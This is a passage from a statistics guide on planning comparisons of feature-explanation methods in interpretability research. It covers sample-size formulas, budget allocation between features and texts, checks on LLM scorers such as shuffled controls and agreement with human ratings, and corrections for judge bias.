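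Another tool, *paired-eval*, comes closer to an equivalence test. When a result is not significant, it can report a "bounded null" along with the effect size that the data rule out. This is more useful than a p-value above 0.05 alone, but the researcher still has to decide whether the remaining possible effects are small enough to ignore.

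## Calculating how many features, and how many examples for each

After measuring the noise and choosing a test, a researcher can calculate the number of features needed with a short formula, using the smallest difference of interest and the standard deviation of the differences between the two methods' scores. The formula accounts only for uncertainty from sampling features. Adding features does not reduce the uncertainty from pipeline conditions such as the corpus, so the numbers below apply to claims that take those conditions as given.

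### The sample-size formula

Let δ be the true gap the study should detect, σ_d the standard deviation of the paired differences across features, and n the number of features.

As with the MDE, 80% power requires δ to be 2.8 standard errors. Write z_α/2 for the 1.96 needed for significance, where α is the 5% false positive rate, and z_β for the 0.84 added for power, where β is the 20% chance of missing the gap. The standard error is σ_d/√n, so:

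δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) σ_d/√n

Solving for n gives:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² σ_d² / δ²

With 5% significance and 80% power, the squared term is 7.85. For 90% power it is 10.5, so the study needs a third more features. If the true gap is zero, an equivalence test with a limit of δ needs about 9% more features than the ordinary test.

Halving the gap or doubling the standard deviation quadruples the number of features required. A researcher who guesses a standard deviation of 0.15 when it is actually 0.20 will plan for little more than half the features the study needs.

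*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) checked the formula on real data. For three pairs of language models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala calculated how many questions would give 80% power, then drew 1,000 random sets of that size. McNemar's test detected the difference between the two models in 80% of the sets, give or take 3 percentage points.

Kotawala also shows that a comparison can give a significant result even when it is underpowered. On HellaSwag, a benchmark with 10,042 questions, two models differed by 0.46 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.049. If the true gap were that size, a study would need about twice as many questions to detect it with 80% power.

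### Miller's worked example

Miller gives a version of the formula for models that answer each question several times:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' expected scores. σ_A² is the variance of model A's score when it answers the same question repeatedly, K_A is the number of answers it gives, and σ_B² and K_B are the same for model B. For explainers, n is the number of features. The formula assumes that the noise in A's scores is unrelated to the noise in B's. This may be false if both explainers are tested on the same texts, and it is then safer to measure the noise in the differences directly.

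Miller's example has two models whose scores have no answer noise and are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Such scores have a variance of 1/12. If the two models' scores correlate at 0.5, the variance of the difference is:

1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/12

The November 2024 version of Miller's paper gives a variance of 1/9 instead, which would be right for a correlation of one third. Miller therefore calculates that detecting a gap of 0.03 takes 969 questions. The correct variance of 1/12 gives 7.85 × (1/12)/0.03², or about 727 questions.

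The same error affects a second example, in which two models give noisy answers to 198 questions. Miller reports that giving ten answers per question instead of one reduces the MDE from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. With a variance of 1/12, the MDE falls from 12.9 to 6.8.

Miller concludes from the first example that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. Even though the correction lowers the number needed in that example, 1,000 is too few for an ordinary benchmark with one answer per question, because the example leaves out answer noise. If every answer is either right or wrong, and the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, each model's answer noise has a variance of 1/6. Detecting the same gap of 0.03 then takes 3,634 questions with one answer each, or 1,018 with ten answers each.

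Ten answers to each of 1,018 questions make 10,180 answers per model, almost three times as many as the single-answer design needs. Collecting several answers per question reduces the number of questions needed but increases the total number of answers, so it makes most sense when questions are scarce. Wang gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Two versions of a model from the same starting point did well on much the same tasks, so the data noise was only about a sixth as large as the prediction noise. Averaging 36 answers per task would cut the standard error to about a quarter. Achieving the same reduction by writing more tasks would take about 8,000 tasks.

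Interpretability researchers are seldom so short of features.

### How many features for typical scores

If both explainers' scores have a standard deviation of σ across features and correlate at ρ, then σ_d² = 2σ²(1 − ρ). The next table uses σ = 0.15, as in the earlier examples.

| True gap | Paired, correlation 0.5 | Paired, correlation 0.8 | Separate samples, per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71 | 29 | 142 |
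| 0.03 | 197 | 79 | 393 |
| 0.02 | 442 | 177 | 883 |
| 0.01 | 1,766 | 707 | 3,532 |

The t-distribution would add about two features to each paired figure, which matters only in the top row.

A correlation of 0.8 instead of 0.5 reduces the number of features needed by 60%, so the correlation is worth measuring. In Kotawala's data on 40 pairs of language models, separate samples needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired design, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53. The factor ranged from 1.33 to 5.39, or correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.81. (Kotawala attributes the formula for separate samples to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is the paired one above.) The correlation between two explainers could fall anywhere in this range or outside it, since none of these data come from descriptions of features.

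Many sample-size calculators handle only separate samples. The researcher can multiply the number per group by 1 − ρ to get the number of pairs, but Kotawala warns that some formulas leave out the factor of 2 that accounts for noise in both groups. In an example with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut then gives 515 questions when the study needs 1,028. A researcher can check a calculator by entering a standard deviation of 0.15 and a gap of 0.05, which should return 142 or 143 per group.

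Comparisons of dictionaries usually fall in the last column. One example is *ScopeSAE* (2026), which proposes a way to find features across a model's layers. For each SAE method, it picks 100 features at random from those that pass activity filters, has GPT-4o score each one against a rubric, and compares the averages. With two separate samples of 100, the MDE is 2.8 × √(2/100), or 0.40 standard deviations, whatever the rubric's scale. Detecting a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations would take 393 features per method.

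If the claim is about one dictionary and the sample covers much of it, the researcher needs fewer features because less of the dictionary remains unknown. For a dictionary of N features, the required number falls from n to n/(1 + n/N). With 16,384 features, the required number falls from 1,766 to about 1,594. This reduction applies only when the scores contain little measurement noise, since covering more of the dictionary does not make each score more precise.

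The second adjustment allows for features that yield no score. Van der Ben and colleagues lost about a quarter of their features across their four corpora on Pythia. At that rate, a researcher who wanted 442 complete features would need to start with about 600.

### Using published standard deviations

The 0.15 is a reasonable figure for fuzzing scores in Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, but the figure differs a great deal for other scores and pipelines. Van der Ben and colleagues report the spread of all four scores for their two explainers on the same Pythia features. The two explainers had similar averages and spreads, so the ICC between their scores is close to the correlation.

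| Score | Standard deviations | ICC | Standard deviation of the difference | Features for a gap of 0.02 | Features for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.187 and 0.174 | 0.57 | 0.168 | about 550 | about 2,200 |
| Detection | 0.058 and 0.047 | 0.75 | 0.038 | about 28 | about 110 |
| Fuzzing | 0.055 and 0.051 | 0.30 | 0.063 | about 78 | about 310 |
| Purity | 0.106 and 0.098 | 0.48 | 0.104 | about 210 | about 850 |

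Detection appears to need twenty times fewer features than simulation, but these detection scores averaged only about 0.64, and the fuzzing scores about 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5. A test that barely distinguishes good descriptions from bad ones also shrinks the gaps between explainers. A gap of 0.02 may then be large, and a researcher who picks a sample size just big enough to detect it will miss most real differences. It is safer to choose the smallest difference of interest relative to the pipeline's score for shuffled descriptions.

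The spread also depends on the text. Simulation scores on Pythia had a standard deviation across features of 0.255 on the Pile and 0.415 on computer code. If the correlation between explainers were the same on both, detecting a given gap would take 2.6 times as many features on code. The standard deviation also differed between two experiments that used the Pile, the same SAE and the same explainer. It was 0.187 in the explainer experiment and 0.255 in the corpus experiment. The larger value nearly doubles the required number of features.

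The correlations are also uncertain. The 95% interval for the simulation ICC runs from 0.36 to 0.73, so the required number of features, listed as 550 in the table, could be anywhere from about 350 to 820.

A pilot study in the researcher's own pipeline avoids most of these problems, but its estimate of the standard deviation is uncertain. Suppose a pilot with 50 features gives a standard deviation of 0.15 for the differences. The 95% interval for the true standard deviation is 0.125 to 0.187, so detecting a gap of 0.02 could take from 308 to 686 features. Using 442 features, the number calculated from 0.15, would leave the study underpowered about half the time. Adding a fifth, for a total of about 530, would be enough in roughly four cases out of five.

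### Simulating bounded, skewed scores

The formula assumes that the average difference is approximately normal. Explanation scores cannot exceed 1, and many of them cluster near the top with a tail of poor ones below. An explainer that is better on average has little room to improve on features that both explainers already describe well. The simulation method of Card and colleagues can take account of this. The steps below simulate a comparison in which explainer A averages 0.76 and B averages 0.74:

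1. Choose the number of features, n = 442, and the number of test texts per feature, m = 200.
2. Describe each explainer's true scores by a beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1. For an average of μ and a standard deviation of 0.15, calculate t = μ(1 − μ)/0.15² − 1. The distribution's two parameters are μt and (1 − μ)t. They are 5.40 and 1.71 for A, and 5.59 and 1.96 for B.
3. For each feature, draw two independent standard normal numbers, u and w, and calculate v = 0.5u + √0.75 × w. This makes u and v correlate at 0.5.
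4. Convert u and v to percentiles with the cumulative normal distribution Φ. Look up u's percentile in A's beta distribution and v's percentile in B's. The results are the feature's true scores under A and B.
5. Add the noise from testing. For each explainer, draw the number of right answers from a binomial distribution with m trials and the true score as the probability of success, then divide by m.
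6. Subtract B's score from A's for every feature and run a paired t-test on the differences. Record whether p is below 0.05 and A is ahead.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 ten thousand times. The share of recorded successes is the power.

This takes about a dozen lines in Python. To check the code, the researcher can set both averages to 0.75. About 2.5% of the runs should then count as successes, because half of the false positives favour B.

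The table of required features gives 442 for this gap, but with 200 texts per feature the power should be about 77%, not 80%, because step 5 adds noise to scores whose true values already have a standard deviation of 0.15. That noise is about 7% of the variance of the differences. With 20 texts per feature it is over 40%, and the power should be about 56%. To restore 80% power, the researcher would need about 480 features with 200 texts each, or 770 features with 20 texts each. The second design uses about a sixth as many texts in total.

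With hundreds of features, the skew makes little difference. The simulation is more useful for samples of 20 or 30 features, for tests such as the Wilcoxon that have no simple formula, and for gaps that come from a few features. For example, a researcher who suspects that B sometimes fails completely can give B a score of 0.5 on a random 5% of features in step 4 and see how the power changes.

### Dividing a budget between features and examples

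A fixed budget can pay for many features with a few test texts each, or for fewer features with many texts. Suppose the researcher tests n features on m texts each. Let σ_b² be the variance between features of the true difference between the explainers, and σ_w² the variance within a feature, from one text to the next. With the pipeline conditions fixed, the earlier formula for the variance of the average difference becomes:

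σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm)

Each feature has a fixed cost c₁, which pays for the two descriptions. Each text costs c₂, which pays for scoring it with both descriptions. The total cost is:

C = n(c₁ + c₂m)

Substituting n = C/(c₁ + c₂m) into the variance and multiplying out gives:

[c₁σ_b² + c₂σ_w² + c₂σ_b²m + c₁σ_w²/m] / C

Only the last two terms in the brackets depend on m. The first of them grows with m and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so c₂σ_b²m = c₁σ_w²/m, and therefore:

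m = √((c₁/c₂) × (σ_w²/σ_b²))

The total budget does not appear in this formula, so a researcher with ten times as much money should test ten times as many features, with the same number of texts for each.

Suppose that describing a feature with both explainers costs 20 times as much as scoring one text, and that σ_w² is 0.16 and σ_b² is 0.01. A within-feature variance of 0.16 means exactly one explainer's description leads to the right answer on about 16% of texts. The best number of texts per feature is √(20 × 16), or about 18. The next table shows what a budget equal to the cost of scoring 10,000 texts buys.

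| Texts per feature | Features | Standard error | MDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 476 | 0.0189 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 400 | 0.0102 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 333 | 0.0088 | 0.025 |
| 18 | 263 | 0.0085 | 0.024 |
| 40 | 166 | 0.0092 | 0.026 |
| 100 | 83 | 0.0118 | 0.033 |
| 200 | 45 | 0.0155 | 0.043 |

Using 10 to 40 texts per feature is nearly as good as using the best number, so rough estimates of the costs and variances are enough. Numbers far outside that range are much worse. With these variances, 200 texts per feature would be best only if describing a feature cost 2,500 times as much as scoring a text. If the descriptions already exist and a new feature costs no more than a new text, the best number falls to 4.

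The formula gives the most precise average, but a researcher may also want to study individual features. With 18 texts, the difference between the explainers on any single feature has a standard error of about 0.09 from the texts alone, which is too large to show on which features one explainer beats the other. A researcher who wants to know that has good reason to use 100 or 200 texts.

The formula also assumes that the score is an average over independent texts. Balanced accuracy comes close to this if each feature has equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, but the AUC and the correlation do not. With few texts, those two scores can also be unstable or impossible to calculate. For them, the researcher can measure the noise in a pilot at two values of m and check whether it halves when m doubles.

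A larger m does not correct a badly chosen set of texts. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested a common shortcut in which half the test examples activate a neuron strongly and the other half are random. The test started with correct labels for the concept a neuron responds to and doubled the number of examples with that label, as if someone had described a neuron for pets as responding to animals. A sound score should fall after this change. The ordinary correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons, but for only 60% when it was calculated from 25 strongly activating examples and 25 random ones.

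An explainer that writes overly broad descriptions could therefore score too high under this shortcut. The shortcut is useful because it needs fewer texts. If one text in a thousand activates a feature, 50 random texts will contain no activating text about 95% of the time. Purely random sampling may need thousands of texts for a rare feature, so m takes up most of the budget.

### More units or more trials: a pilot with people

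In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues ran a pilot to decide how many neurons to test before using human participants to compare the features of six image models. They collected judgements on 80 neurons from DINOv2, the same number per model as in an earlier study by Zimmermann and colleagues. The average score was 0.5555. They then simulated smaller studies by drawing 200 random subsets of 10, 30 or 60 neurons and recording how much the average varied.

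The averages had standard deviations of 0.0291, 0.0142 and 0.0057. Colin and colleagues conclude that 60 neurons match the full result to within 0.006. They call the method bootstrapping, which normally means drawing with replacement, but judging by the numbers, they seem to have drawn without replacement.

If s is the standard deviation of scores across neurons, the average score of n neurons drawn with replacement has a standard deviation of s/√n. Without replacement, it is s/√n × √(1 − n/80), which reaches zero when the subset contains all 80 neurons. Solving for s with the right formula should give roughly the same value for every reported figure.

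| Neurons in the subset | Reported standard deviation | Implied s, with replacement | Implied s, without replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0291 | 0.092 | 0.098 |
| 30 | 0.0142 | 0.078 | 0.098 |
| 60 | 0.0057 | 0.044 | 0.088 |

The last column is nearly constant. The 0.088 is a little low, but with only 200 subsets, each reported figure has an error of about 5%.

The 0.0057 therefore measures how close 60 neurons come to the average of these particular 80. It is a poor estimate of how close they come to the average of the whole model, which has far more neurons. The standard error for the whole-model average is about 0.098/√60, or 0.013, with 60 neurons, more than twice the reported figure. With all 80, it is still about 0.011. Colin and colleagues point out that the 80 neurons only stand in for a much larger population, but their figures leave out the resulting uncertainty.

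They also simulated studies with fewer judgements per neuron. The standard deviation was 0.0376 with one judgement of one image per neuron, 0.0278 with three judgements of one image, and 0.0083 with one judgement of each of ten images. They compared the 0.0278 with the 0.0142 for 30 neurons and concluded that covering more neurons matters more than repeating judgements.

This comparison does not hold the total number of judgements fixed. If the reduced designs kept all 80 neurons, three judgements per neuron make 240. The 30 neurons kept all of their judgements, which must have been more than ten each, or over 300 in total. The design with 30 neurons came out ahead, so taken at face value, the comparison favours more judgements per neuron over more neurons.

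A fairer comparison includes the uncertainty from sampling neurons in both designs and gives them the same number of judgements. For 80 neurons with ten images each, the standard error for the whole model is √(0.011² + 0.0083²), or about 0.014. For 80 neurons with one judgement each, it is √(0.011² + 0.0376²), or 0.039. Using 800 neurons instead divides this by √10, to about 0.012, so the design with more neurons is slightly more precise for the same 800 judgements. These figures are rough, partly because the 0.0083 may also be too small if Colin and colleagues drew the judgements without replacement.

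So their conclusion is probably right, but the advantage is modest when collecting judgements is the only work involved. If each new neuron also required a lot of preparation, ten judgements per neuron could easily be the better design. In the main experiment, they collected 1,677 judgements per model on where in an image a feature was active, spread over 545 to 1,305 SAE features. Most features therefore received only one to three judgements, which suits a comparison of averages but leaves each feature's score very uncertain.

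## Comparing scorer models

The sample-size formula gives the number of features needed to show that one method has a higher average score than another. A higher average is the goal when the same scorer judges two explainers, but it does not make one scorer better than another, because a scorer is a measuring instrument. Suppose scorer X gives a set of descriptions 0.80 on average and scorer Y gives the same descriptions 0.75. X may have used the descriptions better, or it may have picked up hints in the test that are unrelated to them. Testing more features would make the gap more certain but would not show which of these caused it.

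A researcher who has to choose a scorer can check three other things:

- whether its scores agree with human scores or known answers
- whether it gives real descriptions much higher scores than shuffled ones, which belong to other features
- whether it ranks explainers as people do, and ranks them the same way on new features

### Agreement with human ratings

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, treat human evaluation as the gold standard and accept a language-model scorer only if its scores correlate strongly with people's. To compare two scorers, people and both scorers must score the same features. The researcher then calculates each scorer's correlation with the human scores and tests the difference between the two correlations.

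The right test compares the scorers' correlations directly and allows for the fact that both are calculated against the same human scores. A common mistake is to test each correlation against zero and compare the p-values. García-Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, points out that with 120 observations, a correlation of 0.180 is significant and one of 0.179 is not, although they are practically equal.

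Write r₁ and r₂ for the scorers' correlations with the human scores, r₁₂ for their correlation with each other, and n for the number of features. In large samples, the standard error of r₁ − r₂ is √(V/n), where:

V = (1 − r₁²)² + (1 − r₂²)² − 2r₁₂(1 − r₁² − r₂²) + r₁r₂(1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂²)

The first two terms are the uncertainty in each correlation on its own, and the other two account for the overlap. If the scorers largely agree, an unusual sample of features moves both correlations in the same direction, and much of the chance variation cancels.

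Suppose the scorers agree with human ratings at 0.70 and 0.65 and with each other at 0.80. The first two terms add up to 0.594 and the other two to −0.391, so V is 0.202. For 80% power:

n = 7.85 × 0.202 / 0.05² ≈ 635

If people rated a separate sample of features for each scorer, only the first two terms would remain, and the study would need about 1,860 features per group. The required number also depends on how closely the scorers agree with each other:

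| Correlation between the scorers | Features to tell 0.70 from 0.65 | Features to tell 0.70 from 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1,145 | 315 |
| 0.8 | 635 | 176 |
| 0.9 | 337 | 96 |

García-Pérez compared ten versions of this test in simulations and found five acceptable. The first choice was Williams' test, which would need about 620 features in the example. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015) describe *cocor*, a free R package and web page that run all ten.

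None of the ten tests was reliable for every kind of non-normal data. With heavy-tailed data, the false positive rate rose well above 5%, and it rose further with larger samples. Explanation scores are often skewed, so a permutation test is a useful check, provided the researcher first puts both scorers' scores on the same scale. In simulations with summaries of news and other texts, *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* found that a permutation test had the most power and that Williams' test almost never detected a difference. García-Pérez found no such weakness in Williams' test. The summarization paper concludes that the test does worse when correlations are low, which may explain part of the disagreement.

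Paulo and Belrose gave people and five language models the same task, which was to pick the one text out of five that did not activate a feature. Across 56 features, Claude Sonnet 3.5 correlated with the human scores at 0.84, Gemini Flash 2.0 at 0.83, Llama 3.1 70B at 0.77 and Llama 3.1 8B at 0.64. That was enough features to reject the weakest scorer but not to rank the others. The gap between Claude's and Llama 8B's correlations with the human scores is significant (p ≈ 0.002). For the gap between Claude and Llama 70B, which correlated with each other at 0.88, Williams' test gives p ≈ 0.06, and detecting a true gap of that size with 80% power would take about 135 features. Separating Claude from Gemini would take more than 5,000.

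Noise in the human scores lowers both correlations by the same proportion, which narrows the gap between the scorers without favouring either. If 80% of the variance in the human scores reflects stable differences between features, each correlation is √0.8, or 89%, of what it would be with perfectly measured human scores. The observed 0.70 and 0.65 would then be 0.78 and 0.73 without the noise. Noise in one scorer's results lowers only that scorer's correlation, so both scorers need the same number of test texts per feature.

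Correlation also doesn't measure whether scores are too high or too low overall. In Paulo and Belrose's study, people picked the right text 65% of the time and mostly found the features easier to interpret than the models did. A scorer that scores every feature too low by the same amount can still rank them perfectly, but its scores can't reliably show what share of a dictionary is interpretable.

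### Agreement with known answers

For some neurons, the correct explanation is already known. In an image classifier, for example, each neuron in the last layer stands for one class of object. Oikarinen and colleagues used such neurons to test 18 formulas for turning predictions into a score. They paired every neuron with its correct explanation and with incorrect ones, then measured how consistently each formula scored the correct pairs higher. A perfect result is 1, and guessing gives about 0.

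They also ran two sanity checks. One is the random doubling of labels described earlier, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. The other randomly removes half of the correct labels, which imitates one that is too narrow. A sound score should fall in both checks. The next table shows how often the score fell on real neurons for ten of the formulas.

| Score | Fell with labels missing | Fell with extra labels | Correct over incorrect explanations |
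|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation, half strongest and half random examples | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |

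Recall is the share of activating items that fit the explanation, and precision is the share of items fitting the explanation that activate the neuron. F1 combines the two. Intersection over union divides the number of items that both activate the neuron and fit the explanation by the number that do at least one. Only the first five formulas in the table passed. To pass, a formula's score had to fall for more than 90% of neurons in both checks, on both real and idealised neurons.

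Balanced accuracy and AUC are the usual metrics for detection and fuzzing, but they barely penalize overly broad descriptions because most concepts are rare. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 of a million texts, and a description fits those 1,000 and another 1,000. Half of the texts that fit the description don't activate the feature, so F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. But the extra 1,000 are only 0.1% of the inactive texts, so balanced accuracy is still 0.9995.

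Testing equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts does not solve this, because random texts rarely include near misses, such as texts about wild animals when the feature responds only to pets.

Oikarinen and colleagues got nearly the same results when they repeated the extra-labels check with real broader categories instead of random labels, which may imitate real mistakes poorly. A more serious limit is that the checks test the formula and not the scorer model. A model that misreads descriptions will give poor results with any formula.

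*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) included near misses in its test of 300 neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. The test used sentences that fit each explanation as well as sentences that activated the neuron. One neuron, explained as "years, specifically four-digit years", responded to 1959 in one sentence but not to 2003 in another. The average F1 was 0.56 with the original explanations and 0.00 with randomly chosen ones.

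Among these neurons, the simulation score and F1 correlated at −0.1. Every neuron in the sample had a high simulation score, which leaves little variation to correlate, so this result does not show that simulation scores are useless. But an explanation can be far better than a random one and still be wrong about half the time.

### Real and shuffled descriptions

A shuffled control is an easy way to check whether a scorer uses the descriptions at all. If shuffling them barely lowers the score, the score comes from something else in the test.

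Chen looked for such hints in stored fuzzing runs from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their descriptions. The main sample was 1,001 runs on 500 random features of the language model GPT-2 small. A typical run had 20 activating snippets and five non-activating ones. In activating snippets, Neuronpedia's program marked only the tokens with at least 30% of the snippet's peak activation. In non-activating snippets, it marked as many tokens as were active, even weakly, in an average activating snippet. As a result, non-activating snippets had 3.6 marks on average, while activating ones had 1.9.

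This difference let the mark-counting rule described earlier reach a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the two language-model scorers, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. The rule outputs "no" when a snippet has the number of marks that the program gives to non-activating snippets, and "yes" otherwise.

A version that uses only the marks in the run, without this number, reached 0.905. In Chen's preregistered test on 500 new features, it reached 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them with a published version of the scoring code, which also reproduced the stored order of the snippets.

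Simulation data had a similar problem. In 91% of the activating snippets, the strongest activation was on the middle token. Predicting activity only on that token gave an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations.

A scorer may not have used a hint that was available to it. When Chen redrew the marks so that both kinds of snippet had similar numbers, the counting rule fell to chance (0.499), but the Llama scorer's balanced accuracy hardly changed (difference −0.001, 95% interval −0.005 to 0.003). The evidence is less reassuring for Gemini, which accepted activating snippets 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, compared with 4 points for Llama. Snippets with an unmarked middle may be harder, but that would not easily explain why Gemini's drop was so much larger than Llama's.

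Chen removed the position hint by cutting 64-token windows from ordinary web text so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. It produced the average simulation scores given earlier, 0.331 with real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The real description did better for 46 of the 49 features. With Llama 3.1 8B as the scorer on the same windows, the averages were 0.194 and 0.019, and the real description did better for 41 features.

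A few dozen features are enough to show that either scorer uses the descriptions, because the gap between real and shuffled descriptions is large. Showing that one scorer separates real from shuffled descriptions better than the other requires more features. Even if Jev succeeded on every feature where Llama did, the two would disagree on only five features, and an exact McNemar test gives p = 0.06 for five disagreements in the same direction. Comparing the size of the separation on each feature would use more of the data. If the difference between the two scorers' separations had a standard deviation of 0.25 across features, which is only a guess, detecting an average difference of 0.05 would require about 196 features.

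Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about a description only if the scorer beats, on the same items, every chosen rule that ignores the description, and fails to beat those rules when the descriptions are shuffled. Chen also recommends reporting the best such rule next to each score, cutting windows at random positions, and marking both kinds of snippet the same way. For simulation scores, Chen recommends reporting how much of the score comes from predictions within texts rather than from distinguishing active texts from inactive ones.

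These findings cast doubt on the level of published scores. Chen does not show that published orderings of features or dictionaries are wrong, and some evidence suggests that they still hold. Jev's ranking of the 49 features on the stored snippets correlated at 0.73 with its ranking on natural windows. Descriptions by GPT-4o mini beat those by GPT-3.5 Turbo by 0.098 on the stored snippets and by 0.062 on the natural windows, although the second gap was not significant with so few features. For one pair of dictionaries with a published fuzzing gap of 0.03, matching the marks changed the gap by only 0.004.

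But this is weak evidence that the orderings are right. Chen gave half the features a position hint to see whether the ranking test would detect it, and the test never did in 200 attempts. It could also have missed a real distortion of similar size.

### Stable rankings of explainers

Most papers use a scorer to rank explainers, so a direct way to check a scorer is to see whether people rank the explainers the same way. The simplest measure is the share of explainer pairs that the scorer and the human raters put in the same order. But this measure counts reversing two nearly tied explainers as heavily as reversing two that clearly differ.

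*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) proposes a softer measure for machine translation. For each pair of systems, the researcher runs a one-sided permutation test on the human ratings and another on the automatic scores. Call the p-values p_h and p_m. Soft pairwise accuracy is the average, over all pairs, of:

1 − |p_h − p_m|

Suppose human ratings favour explainer A over B with p = 0.02. A scorer that also favours A, with p = 0.10, gets a score of 0.92 for this pair, while one that favours B, with p = 0.90, gets 0.12. If human ratings do not clearly distinguish the two explainers, a human p-value of 0.45 and a scorer p-value of 0.55 give a score of 0.90, even though the scorer reverses the human ranking.

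Both tests should use the same features. If people rated 100 features and the scorer rated 10,000, even a tiny difference could push the scorer's p-value close to 0 or 1, and the scorer would seem to disagree with people only because it had more data.

The number of explainers limits this check more than the number of features. Four explainers make six pairs, so one reversed pair changes the simple measure by 17 percentage points. Testing whether a scorer ranks explainers well in general requires many explainers, preferably from several model families.

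Researchers don't need human ratings to check whether a ranking of explainers repeats on new features. They can split the features at random, rank the explainers on each half, and compare the two rankings. If the rankings differ, that is a reason to add features or improve the scorer. Rankings that agree can still be wrong, because a scorer that always gives higher scores to long descriptions will put the same explainers first on both halves.

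### Bias that more features cannot remove

A scorer could give higher scores to descriptions written by its own model family, perhaps because their wording is easier for it to interpret. Suppose explainers A and B are equally good, but the scorer gives A's descriptions an extra 0.03. The power figures from the first worked example, 17% with 25 features and 98% with 400, then become false positive rates.

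Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, make the same point about machine translation, where a large sample of automatic scores makes the variance very small but leaves the bias. Using scorers from several families helps if their biases differ, but it does not remove a bias they share, such as a preference for longer descriptions.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real-data example in which two language models judged Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but it came out 12.7 points behind with Mistral Large as the judge and 11.5 points behind with Gemma 4 31B. Both 95% intervals excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Gemma 3. Gemma 4 31B is from the same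 family as Gemma 3, so researchers cannot assume that a judge's family bias always favors its own family.

### Correcting a scorer with human labels

A small set of human judgements can correct this kind of error. For detection and fuzzing, the researcher already knows which texts activate the feature, so people are needed to assess how good the description is for a human reader. They could do the detection task themselves or decide whether each description is acceptable.

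Consider the yes/no case first. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the human labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity, the share of acceptable items it accepts, and its specificity, the share of unacceptable items it rejects. The corrected rate is:

(judge's acceptance rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and half the descriptions are truly acceptable, it will accept 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of them. The formula gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 50%, which is the true rate.

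The correction removes bias but adds noise, because the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that another approach, prediction-powered inference, has a smaller variance in large samples. It starts from the average human label and uses the judge only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample:

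estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled items − judge's average on labelled items)

The researcher chooses λ to make the variance as small as possible. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the human labels, the best λ is zero and the estimate is simply the human average. The formulas in these two papers give the number of human labels needed for a 95% interval 0.10 wide, with the judge from the example and an unlimited number of its verdicts:

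| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | 640 |
| Human labels alone | 384 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 240 |

Lee and colleagues also describe a case in which about 200 labels give an interval this narrow, but the corrected rate is zero, which cuts off the interval's lower half. By their analysis, a judge that is equally accurate on acceptable and unacceptable items must be right about 85% of the time before their correction can improve on human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition for improving on human labels. The advantage of their method is that it still works when the share of acceptable items in the labelled set differs from the share in the set being studied. Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled features to be a random sample of those being studied, so the researcher should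 not pick the most interesting ones to label.

To compare two explainers, people need to label descriptions from both. In Fiedler's biology example, the gap between the models was −12.7 points, which had the wrong sign, and correcting both models with the same error rates widened it to −33. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model gave the right sign, but its estimates of about 14 to 15 points were too large. When the judge is this inaccurate, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of searching for a better correction.

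Gao and colleagues apply prediction-powered inference directly to the paired differences between two systems, which also suits graded scores. Suppose a scorer puts explainer A ahead by 0.050 on 10,000 features. On 200 others, chosen at random, the scorer puts A ahead by 0.055 and people put it ahead by 0.020. With λ = 0.6, the corrected gap is:

0.020 + 0.6 × (0.050 − 0.055) = 0.017

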